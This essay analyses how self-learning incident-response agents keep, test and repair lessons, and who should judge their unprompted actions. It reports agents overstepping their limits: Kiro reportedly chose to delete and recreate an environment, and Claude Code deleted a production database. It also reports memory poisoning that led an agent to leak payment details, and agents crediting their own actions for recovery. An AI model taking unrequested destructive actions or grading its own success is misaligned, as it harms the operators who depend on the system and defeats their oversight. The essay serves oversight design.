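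Suppose 10 per cent of a detector's firings are normally false, and an engineer wants to know if the share rises to 30 per cent. A false firing is three times as likely at the higher share, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to a running total. A true firing is 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 7/9 as likely, so it adds ln(7/9), or about −0.25. The total never goes below zero, so a long good record can't hide a recent change. The alarm threshold is 3.

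| Firing | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0 |
| 2 | False | 1.10 |
| 3 | True | 0.85 |
| 4 | True | 0.60 |
| 5 | False | 1.69 |
| 6 | False | 2.79 |
| 7 | True | 2.54 |
| 8 | False | 3.64, alarm |

The engineer also needs to know how long the alarm usually takes. When 30 per cent of firings are false, each firing adds an average of 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154. When 10 per cent are false, each firing subtracts about 0.116. Wald's approximation, a standard result for sums that stop at a boundary, gives:

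firings to detect the change ≈ (3 + e⁻³ − 1) ÷ 0.154 ≈ 13

firings between false alarms of the CUSUM ≈ (e³ − 3 − 1) ÷ 0.116 ≈ 140

Both figures are too low because the approximation assumes the total stops exactly at 3, whereas in the table it jumped from 2.54 to 3.64. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) warns that ignoring this overshoot can seriously underestimate the time between false alarms.

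*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives a more exact way to calculate the wait for an alarm. It treats the total as a series of attempts, each starting at zero and ending when the total returns to zero or triggers the alarm. The average wait is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance that it ends in an alarm. With 10 per cent false firings, an attempt lasts about 1.8 firings and has a 0.77 per cent chance of ending in an alarm, so false alarms come about 240 firings apart. By the same method, detecting the change takes about 17 firings.

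A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that, for a threshold *h*, false alarms are at least e^*h* firings apart on average. An engineer who wants an average of at least 100 firings between false alarms could set the threshold at 4.7.

If the detector fires once a month, even the optimistic figure of 13 firings takes more than a year to reach. The developers may have changed the service many times by then. Lessons about rare faults therefore need active testing.

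After each release, an engineer could run SDO's detectors on saved snapshots of healthy services, real faults and look-alike faults. This takes little compute because the detectors don't call a language model. The results could expose a newly broken detector within a day, but they wouldn't show what share of live alarms are false, because that depends on how often each situation occurs. To test the playbook as well, the engineer would have to inject the fault and let the agent repair it.

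### Which old lessons to keep

A company could also delete old lessons. *Incident Memory* reduces the weight of stored facts as they age, at a different rate for each of four kinds of fact. It scores each fact by multiplying this weight by the fact's similarity to the current query.

| Kind of fact | Example | Half-life | Weight left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How a database table is organised | 5 years | 87% |
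| Behavioural | A seasonal pattern | 2 years | 71% |
| Contextual | How a team works | 90 days | 6% |
| Ephemeral | A note about one incident | 7 days | Almost none |

The system also returns only the newest unexpired fact of each kind on a given topic. In a test on a controlled collection of 1,000 facts, it returned no stale facts, whereas a simple wiki-style store returned them in 36 per cent of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the zero follows from the design, so their retrieval results are more informative. On average, 53.2 per cent of the top five results were relevant with four rates of decay, compared with 45.7 per cent with no decay and 39.4 per cent with a single rate, which was therefore worse than no decay at all.

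Decay works even when nobody notices that a fact has gone out of date, so a forgotten workaround fades by itself. But Du describes fixed expiry rules as predictable and blind to context, and gradual decay has a similar weakness. If the system had classed a note about renewing a security certificate once a year as contextual, the note would have lost 94 per cent of its weight by the time the agent next needed it. A structural fact, however, keeps nearly all its weight the day after a developer makes it false. If one of the system's playbooks goes out of date, only a fall in the number of supporting cases can reveal it.

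SDO's policy of keeping unused playbooks adds little overhead while the system is healthy, because only the detectors run. It also suits infrastructure, where a fault can disappear for a year and then return from the same cause.

SDO's weakness is that its reviews can come too late. When SDO marks a playbook for review after a code change, the responder looks at it only at its next reflection, which follows an incident. The responder might therefore use an outdated playbook during that incident. It confirms the fault before it acts, but the repair may still be outdated. For example, the release may still be leaking memory, but a change in the data format may have made a rollback unsafe.

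I think it is better to keep rare lessons but retest them as they age and when the code changes. Until a lesson passes its retest, the agent could use it to suggest a diagnosis but not to change the live system. This keeps the knowledge of rare faults that SDO's designers want to protect, without relying on it indefinitely.

### Finding and removing a wrong lesson

Suppose the tests show that a change in memory caused the October decline, and the agent has saved 64 versions of its memory since April. An engineer can test the middle version to see which half contains the change, then repeat the process on that half. Six rounds will identify the version that introduced the change if one change caused the whole decline, though each round needs enough runs to rule out chance.

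A version may contain several new lessons. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates their effects by returning the agent to the moment before an action and neutralising one retrieved memory at a time. In an airline-booking example, the agent sent payment details to an attacker, and only neutralising a routine-looking memory prevented this. The memory that looked most suspicious was harmless.

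This takes one extra run per memory, and more runs to allow for chance. Pan and colleagues therefore do it offline and train a smaller model on the results to estimate the risk during live work. They designed the method mainly for malicious memories, but an engineer could use the same replays to investigate an honest mistake. Testing one memory at a time can fail if two notes recommend a restart, because the agent may follow one when the other is removed.

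Once the engineer has identified lesson A as the cause, deleting that one sentence is not enough, because the agent can derive it again from the restarts it prompted. A fuller repair has four steps:

1. Quarantine lesson A, so that the agent can't retrieve it but engineers can still examine it.
2. Trace the notes, detectors and trajectories that it influenced, and stop the agent from learning from the affected trajectories.
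3. Restore the last memory from before lesson A, then add back later lessons that don't depend on it.
4. Rerun the test incidents. Then let the agent learn from some new ones and test it again, in case it writes lesson A a second time.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining a record and capturing its history before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A bad record can also have effects outside the agent's memory. The system in *MemTX* (2026) revokes a wrong belief, quarantines the summaries built on it, reverses actions where possible, and logs the others, such as a refund already paid, as irreversible.

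Tracing works only if the agent recorded which memories it used. If one of these links is missing, the trace can miss everything the agent later derived through it. In tests of another repair system, *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) reports that removing 1 per cent of the links produced a leakage rate of 17.7 per cent, because affected records escaped the clean-up.

Restoring SDO's whole repository to an old version could bring back application faults that developers have since fixed, so the engineer should restore only the memory files. A corrected detector then takes effect after the next redeployment.

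Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested how well such repairs last in 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support. They identified the faulty memories for each method in advance. Their own method traces what depended on those memories, keeps anything with independent support and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. They then asked the last question again with the repaired memory.

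| Repair method | Correct after repair | Share of those that failed again | Correct both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, then rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then rerun every step possible | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |
| Repair by a language-model judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |

The "correct both times" column combines the two published rates. The selective method had the best immediate result, but the judge's repairs were more likely to be correct both times. Repairs made by rerunning everything possible lasted best, at about four times the cost of the selective method. The extra model calls are probably worth it for a lesson that could interrupt payments. Stale memories were the hardest to repair. With the selective method, 78.1 per cent of the repaired cases involving them failed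 again.

The experiment provides less evidence about lessons derived from a faulty one. The method examined 143 derived memories, classified 141 as independently supported, and quarantined none. Its test of support is also lenient, because one unaffected source is enough even if that source backs only part of the conclusion. In the payment example, a note that combines lesson A with a correct fact about the database might stay in use.

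Repair can also require the original records. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes in 48 cases using only the notes themselves, and never recovered 90 per cent of the new model's normal performance. With the full histories, they reached that level in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the model change. The payment company should therefore keep the trajectories that lesson A influenced, but store them where the agent cannot learn from them.

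## Who judges an action nobody requested

An engineer who asks an agent to roll back a release can check whether it did, but when the agent acts unprompted, she has no request to check against. Suppose the payment company's agent notices at three in the morning that memory use has climbed steadily since the evening's release. Latency is well within the objective and no alert has fired. The agent rolls back the release, and in the morning the service is healthy.

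Someone now has to settle four questions about the rollback.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Was there a problem? | Evidence of a leak, as opposed to a cache that was filling normally |
| Was acting warranted? | The chance and cost of an outage, as they looked at three o'clock, set against the cost of a rollback |
| Was the action right? | Evidence that a rollback would stop the leak without damaging data |
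| Was it within the agent's authority? | A permission, written before that night, for unattended rollbacks of this service |

Authority is the easiest question to answer, because an engineer can compare the action with a list. If a rollback saves the service but breaks the rules, the agent shouldn't store it as an example to follow.

Whether there was a problem is harder to settle. The service had not breached its objective, so the answer depends on how credible the threat of a breach was. After the rollback, the service would look the same whether the rollback had prevented a breach or the release had been harmless. An agent that counts every rollback as a success when no breach follows will learn to roll back more and more often.

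Engineers can have the agent record a prediction before it acts, such as "without a rollback, latency will pass half a second by nine o'clock". To check it, they can run the same release in a test copy with the night's traffic. Where waiting is safe, a program can also hold back some actions at random, much as Narya's options included doing nothing. Suppose the agent gives 100 such warnings, the program holds back 20 rollbacks, and five of those 20 services breach their objective. Then about a quarter of the warnings were real, and roughly 60 of the 80 rollbacks carried out prevented no breach.

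Those 60 rollbacks were not necessarily mistakes. If a rollback removes the risk completely, it is worth doing when:

probability of an outage × cost of the outage > cost of the rollback

If an outage costs $10,000 and a rollback costs $500, the agent should roll back whenever the probability of an outage is above 5 per cent. Five breaches in 20 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 11 to 47 per cent, all of which is above that threshold. If a rollback costs $3,000, the threshold rises to 30 per cent, which is inside that range, so the same evidence is not enough to decide whether to roll back.

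### Six possible judges

| Judge | What it can see | How it tends to err | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own trajectory | Treats recovery as proof of its diagnosis | A favourable verdict ends the task and becomes a lesson |
| A second model | Whatever record it receives | Accepts a plausible story, and may share the first model's blind spots | Nothing directly, though one vendor may sell both models |
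| The on-call engineer | The live system, and things colleagues mention that reach no log | Approves too readily when tired or rushed | Fewer interruptions |
| The service owner | Customers' complaints, costs and plans | May not understand the mechanism | A good record for the service |
| A post-incident review | The whole timeline and the outcome | Judges with hindsight, and meets only after an incident | Participants may want to avoid blame |
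| An outside auditor or regulator | Records that the company keeps and hands over | Lacks local knowledge and arrives late | Little, unless the company is a paying client |

SDO's deployment test showed that the agent is the weakest judge of its own success. The three o'clock rollback would not get a post-incident review, because no incident occurred. To check actions like it, the company would have to deliberately review some nights without incidents.

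The service owner is the natural judge of what the agent is authorized to do and how much harm an outage would do, and can settle both before the agent acts. The on-call engineer is better placed to judge the mechanism. Neither can be the only judge, because a model sometimes finds things they would miss. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, Palcuie describes a burst of server errors on New Year's Eve. Claude traced them to about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images, then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them dormant. It concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report and investigated no further.

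### How far model judges agree with experts

SREGym's model judge matched an expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Clark and colleagues had injected the faults, so the judge could compare each diagnosis with a known answer. A judge of the three o'clock rollback must decide whether the explanation is true without a known answer to check it against.

Palcuie gives a reason to doubt that a model can do this reliably. Claude's servers keep a cache of work already done on each prompt. When a fault destroys the cache, they have to redo that work, so the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Every time Palcuie showed Claude the graph of requests and errors, it concluded that demand had grown and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. Adding the correction to the agent's instruction file fixed this case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in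 other cases. A second model shown the same graph might well approve the wrong diagnosis.

How closely model judges agree with people depends on the question, according to studies in neighbouring fields. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. Agreement was high on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action, and lower on whether it was brief enough. The model judges were almost unanimous on the causal criteria, more so than the people were, but they could all be making the same mistake.

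Experts also disagree with one another, so a model's agreement with "the experts" has limited meaning. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 medical studies in which model judges agreed with experts 66 to 96 per cent of the time, with a median of 83 per cent. In one of them, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51 per cent.

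A company should therefore measure how often its own engineers agree before it tests a model against them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) has a suitable design. Two experts and two models rate the same 60 items, drawn from 12 cases of faults in heavy-vehicle software, and the experts are compared with each other and with each model. One of the model judges, Claude Sonnet 5, also wrote the hypotheses, so the researchers report the model judges separately in case it favours its own work. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which tests models on finding root causes in cloud systems, avoids this problem by using a judge that is not among the models it tests. A person also annotates the same samples to check the judge.

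Plain agreement is also a poor measure when mistakes are rare. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an engineer and a judge model each flag 10 of the agent's 1,000 actions as wrong, but none of the same ones. They agree on the 980 actions that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 98 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02 per cent, so kappa is about −0.01. The company could truthfully advertise 98 per cent agreement even though the judge model missed all ten actions the engineer flagged.

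*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents stay within their permitted boundaries, reports a similar pattern. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 on damage to the environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources. The researchers attribute the low values largely to how seldom those violations occurred. A few disagreements can swing kappa when positive cases are so rare, so the figures don't prove that the judge is useless, but nobody has shown that it can detect the violations an infrastructure owner would worry about most.

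### Hindsight and automation bias

People's tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes is well documented. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave anaesthetists descriptions of the same medical care with different endings. When the patient's injury was permanent instead of temporary, the share who rated the care appropriate fell by about 30 percentage points. Reviewers of the three o'clock rollback would probably be more likely to call it reckless if it had corrupted some payment records, even though the agent would have had the same evidence when it acted.

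A company can reduce this bias by showing reviewers only what the agent knew when it acted and revealing the outcome after they give a verdict. This requires a record of what the agent knew at the time. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends a "decision trace" for every action. The trace contains the inputs the agent saw, the policies in force, the model version, the hypotheses it considered and rejected, the action and the outcome. For unprompted actions, the trace should also include the agent's prediction.

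Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight task, some of them with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event more often than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it.

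Anecdotes from operations fit this pattern. Palcuie says that Claude's mistaken capacity diagnosis immediately sways new members of his team. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". In conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association, a speaker asserts that human oversight "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp suggestions, but this is an opinion and not a measurement.

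The payment company could measure how well its own engineers catch mistakes by mixing 20 recommendations it knows to be wrong into the approval queue and blocking their execution. If engineers approve six, their review catches about 70 per cent of such mistakes. The company could also have engineers write down their diagnosis of some incidents before they see the agent's, which would help keep them in practice. Palcuie worries that engineers who no longer handle easy incidents will be poorly prepared for the hard ones, and they would presumably also become worse at judging the agent's work.

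### When a verdict becomes a lesson

Vendors already turn judgments into memory, but they differ in whose judgments they use. Azure SRE Agent's review of its own sessions includes an "Investigation Quality Score" from 1 to 5. The score rates completeness, according to the Microsoft blog post *Never Explain Context Twice* (Kovacevic, 2025). An agent could therefore get a 5 for a thorough investigation that identifies the wrong cause, so a high score doesn't show that a session's lessons are trustworthy.

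Datadog, which sells monitoring software, relies on engineers to judge the conclusions of its agent, Bits AI SRE. At the end of an investigation, the engineer marks the conclusion as right or wrong and can supply the real root cause. Datadog's *Knowledge Sources* says that all feedback creates memories, which the agent may select in later investigations. The company advises engineers to name the cause, not a symptom, and to link to the evidence. This is good advice, but the documentation describes no test of the correction before the agent uses it. A tired engineer who wrote "restart the pod" would have created lesson A by hand. Engineers can view and delete the memories afterwards.

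Datadog also lets a company use an instruction file to list in advance events that look like faults but are normal, such as a nightly job that raises processor use between 02:00 and 02:30. Such an entry could make the agent ignore a real fault at that hour, so the sample file includes an instruction to check for any additional impact before classifying the signal as expected.

The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, has an AI agent investigate production incidents and leaves the decisions to engineers. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent started work without anyone asking it to, and within 14 minutes it posted a diagnosis that linked each claim to the query behind it. The engineer on call read it and chose what to do. Reads make up 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls, and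 its access to AWS accounts is read-only. For ambiguous judgments, the system asks models from three providers and collects more evidence if they disagree.

Engineers' corrections go into every future session of the Kiro team's agent, which also drafts new playbooks that people review. Somarouthu also reports a failure in which the pipeline that captures lessons accepted whatever text was pending. A wrong correction reaches every later investigation, so it can do more harm than a wrong playbook that the agent opens only for one kind of alarm.

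In a design that Anthropic teaches in its course material, an agent checks a service's measurements without being asked and writes up any anomaly. The service's owner then fixes the problem, schedules a fix or dismisses the warning, and dismissals adjust the thresholds for future warnings. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but an owner who dismisses real warnings because the week is busy will get fewer of them later, and the drop will look like an improvement.

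Post-mortems can carry errors in the same way. Palcuie finds that Claude writes readable, convincing post-mortems but jumps to a single root cause. He has seen unreviewed ones spread through a company and damage its shared understanding. His team has Claude insert a "todo" wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the document as official until a person has resolved every todo. This doesn't catch errors Claude is confident about.

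### What a random sample can find

Nobody will review every unprompted action, so the company has to choose which ones to read. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 10 of them are wrong, and an engineer reviews 50 at random. Each wrong action has a 95 per cent chance of escaping the sample, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An engineer who recognises every wrong action in the sample has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one in a given month. If the engineer recognises only 70 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 30 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would take about 260 reviews a month, even if the engineer recognised every wrong action.

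A sample with no errors is therefore weak reassurance. Fifty correct actions in a row are consistent with an error rate of almost 6 per cent, or nearly 60 wrong actions a month. Samples become more informative as they add up. If the error rate stays at 1 per cent, a year of monthly samples will almost certainly contain at least one mistake and give a reasonable estimate of the rate. But the agent's lessons may change several times in that year, and an estimate that combines results from different versions of its memory doesn't give the error rate of any one version.

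Random sampling is worst at finding a single disastrous action. If the agent deletes one production database in a month, a sample of 50 actions has a 5 per cent chance of including the deletion, and even if it does, the review happens after the data is gone.

### Review before what cannot be undone

The company should therefore review irreversible actions before they happen and sample the rest afterwards. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, such as deleting data or sending refunds. An engineer with time for 50 reviews can check all 40 in advance and 10 of the others at random. This leaves most reversible actions unchecked. If eight of those 960 are wrong, the engineer has only about an 8 per cent chance of finding any of them. For reversible actions, the company has to rely mainly on health checks and on tests of the lessons themselves.

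Vendors object that people cannot keep up. NeuBird AI, which sells an agent that acts as incident commander, said some customers had millions of alerts a day when they signed up (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). The company has an interest in making this claim, and the article comes from paid event coverage, but even one million alerts a day is nearly 12 a second, which no team could read.

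But that is an argument against reviewing alerts, and few alerts need an irreversible response. The example above has 40 a month, which is fewer than two a day. If an agent takes hundreds of irreversible actions a day, I would conclude that it has too much authority, not that review is impractical.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, suggests keeping such a queue short by having software filter out policy violations automatically, so only ambiguous cases reach a person. Under its guidance, each request includes the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default. The company using the agents logs who decided and why, and monitors the length of the queue. A second agent can also reduce the reviewers' load. At the software company LaunchDarkly,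 one agent can rewrite or reject another's plan before an engineer reviews the resulting code change.

During an outage, waiting for approval carries its own risk. Often the agent can take a reversible step first, such as sending traffic to another region, and leave the irreversible one to a person. If no reversible step exists, the owner has to decide beforehand whether it is riskier to wait or to let the agent act without approval.

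The agent should not decide for itself which actions are reversible. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live site and years of course data while using Anthropic's Claude Code, though he recovered the data with help from AWS. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. The tool treated the deletion as a clean-up of duplicates, so a rule that required approval for "dangerous" actions might not have stopped it, but a separate program that blocks every deletion of a production database would have.

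### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an outage in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption. On this account, engineers had asked for help with a problem and let Kiro make changes, and the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which nobody had requested. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

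Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters and described it as brief. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

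The two sides also disagree about where a second incident occurred. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The main accounts are compatible. Kiro was able to delete the environment because of the access controls, and it did so because it chose to. Amazon's reply does not mention the deletion. An operator could have corrected the access controls before Kiro ran, so they are a defensible choice of root cause. But the first account suggests tighter permissions and peer review, while the second suggests testing whether the agent proposes to delete an environment when a smaller repair would do. A company could easily adopt both, but would have less reason to think of the test if it had classified the incident as user error.

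Amazon also said, according to The Decoder, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That comparison depends on how the company classifies events like this one. Amazon was judging its own failure, and it sells Kiro to customers. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and may have had motives too. Neither side has supplied the agent's log in these accounts, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

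A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and that the later one omitted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon answered that only one incident had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". By Amazon's account, an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributed the wide impact to systems that let one user's error spread. A checker of agents' lessons would still want to count the case, because the AI tool passed on outdated information to an engineer who trusted it.

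An independent outside judge can still be poorly informed. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classified the Amazon outages as an AI incident. The monitor's AI-generated summary attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code, but Amazon says none of the March incidents involved AI-written code. The OECD cautions that the monitor does not represent its official views.

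### What EU law requires

A regulator can demand records that a journalist cannot. Most of the relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

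Critical digital infrastructure includes cloud and data-centre services, but the term "safety component" narrows the category considerably. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that rolls back payment software would therefore probably fall outside Annex III, even if its mistakes cost customers a lot of money. An agent that prevents dangerous overheating in a data centre would be more likely to qualify.

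Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout a covered system's lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would be too short for some lessons, since the fault Mayo describes at PagerDuty returned after more than two years.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a covered agent could still act unprompted.

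Article 15 comes closest to addressing wrong lessons. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. Lesson A creates such a loop when it prompts restarts and the records of those restarts then support it. The article's wording seems broad enough to include files of playbooks, though it was probably not written with them in mind. It sets no test for whether a company has done enough.

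The Act also leaves the first judgment to the provider, which has an interest in the outcome. The provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, subject to outer deadlines that run from when it learns of the incident. A provider that sincerely classifies an outage as user error may never file a report.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. A company that starts logging only in December 2027 will have no record of how its agent learned its earlier lessons.
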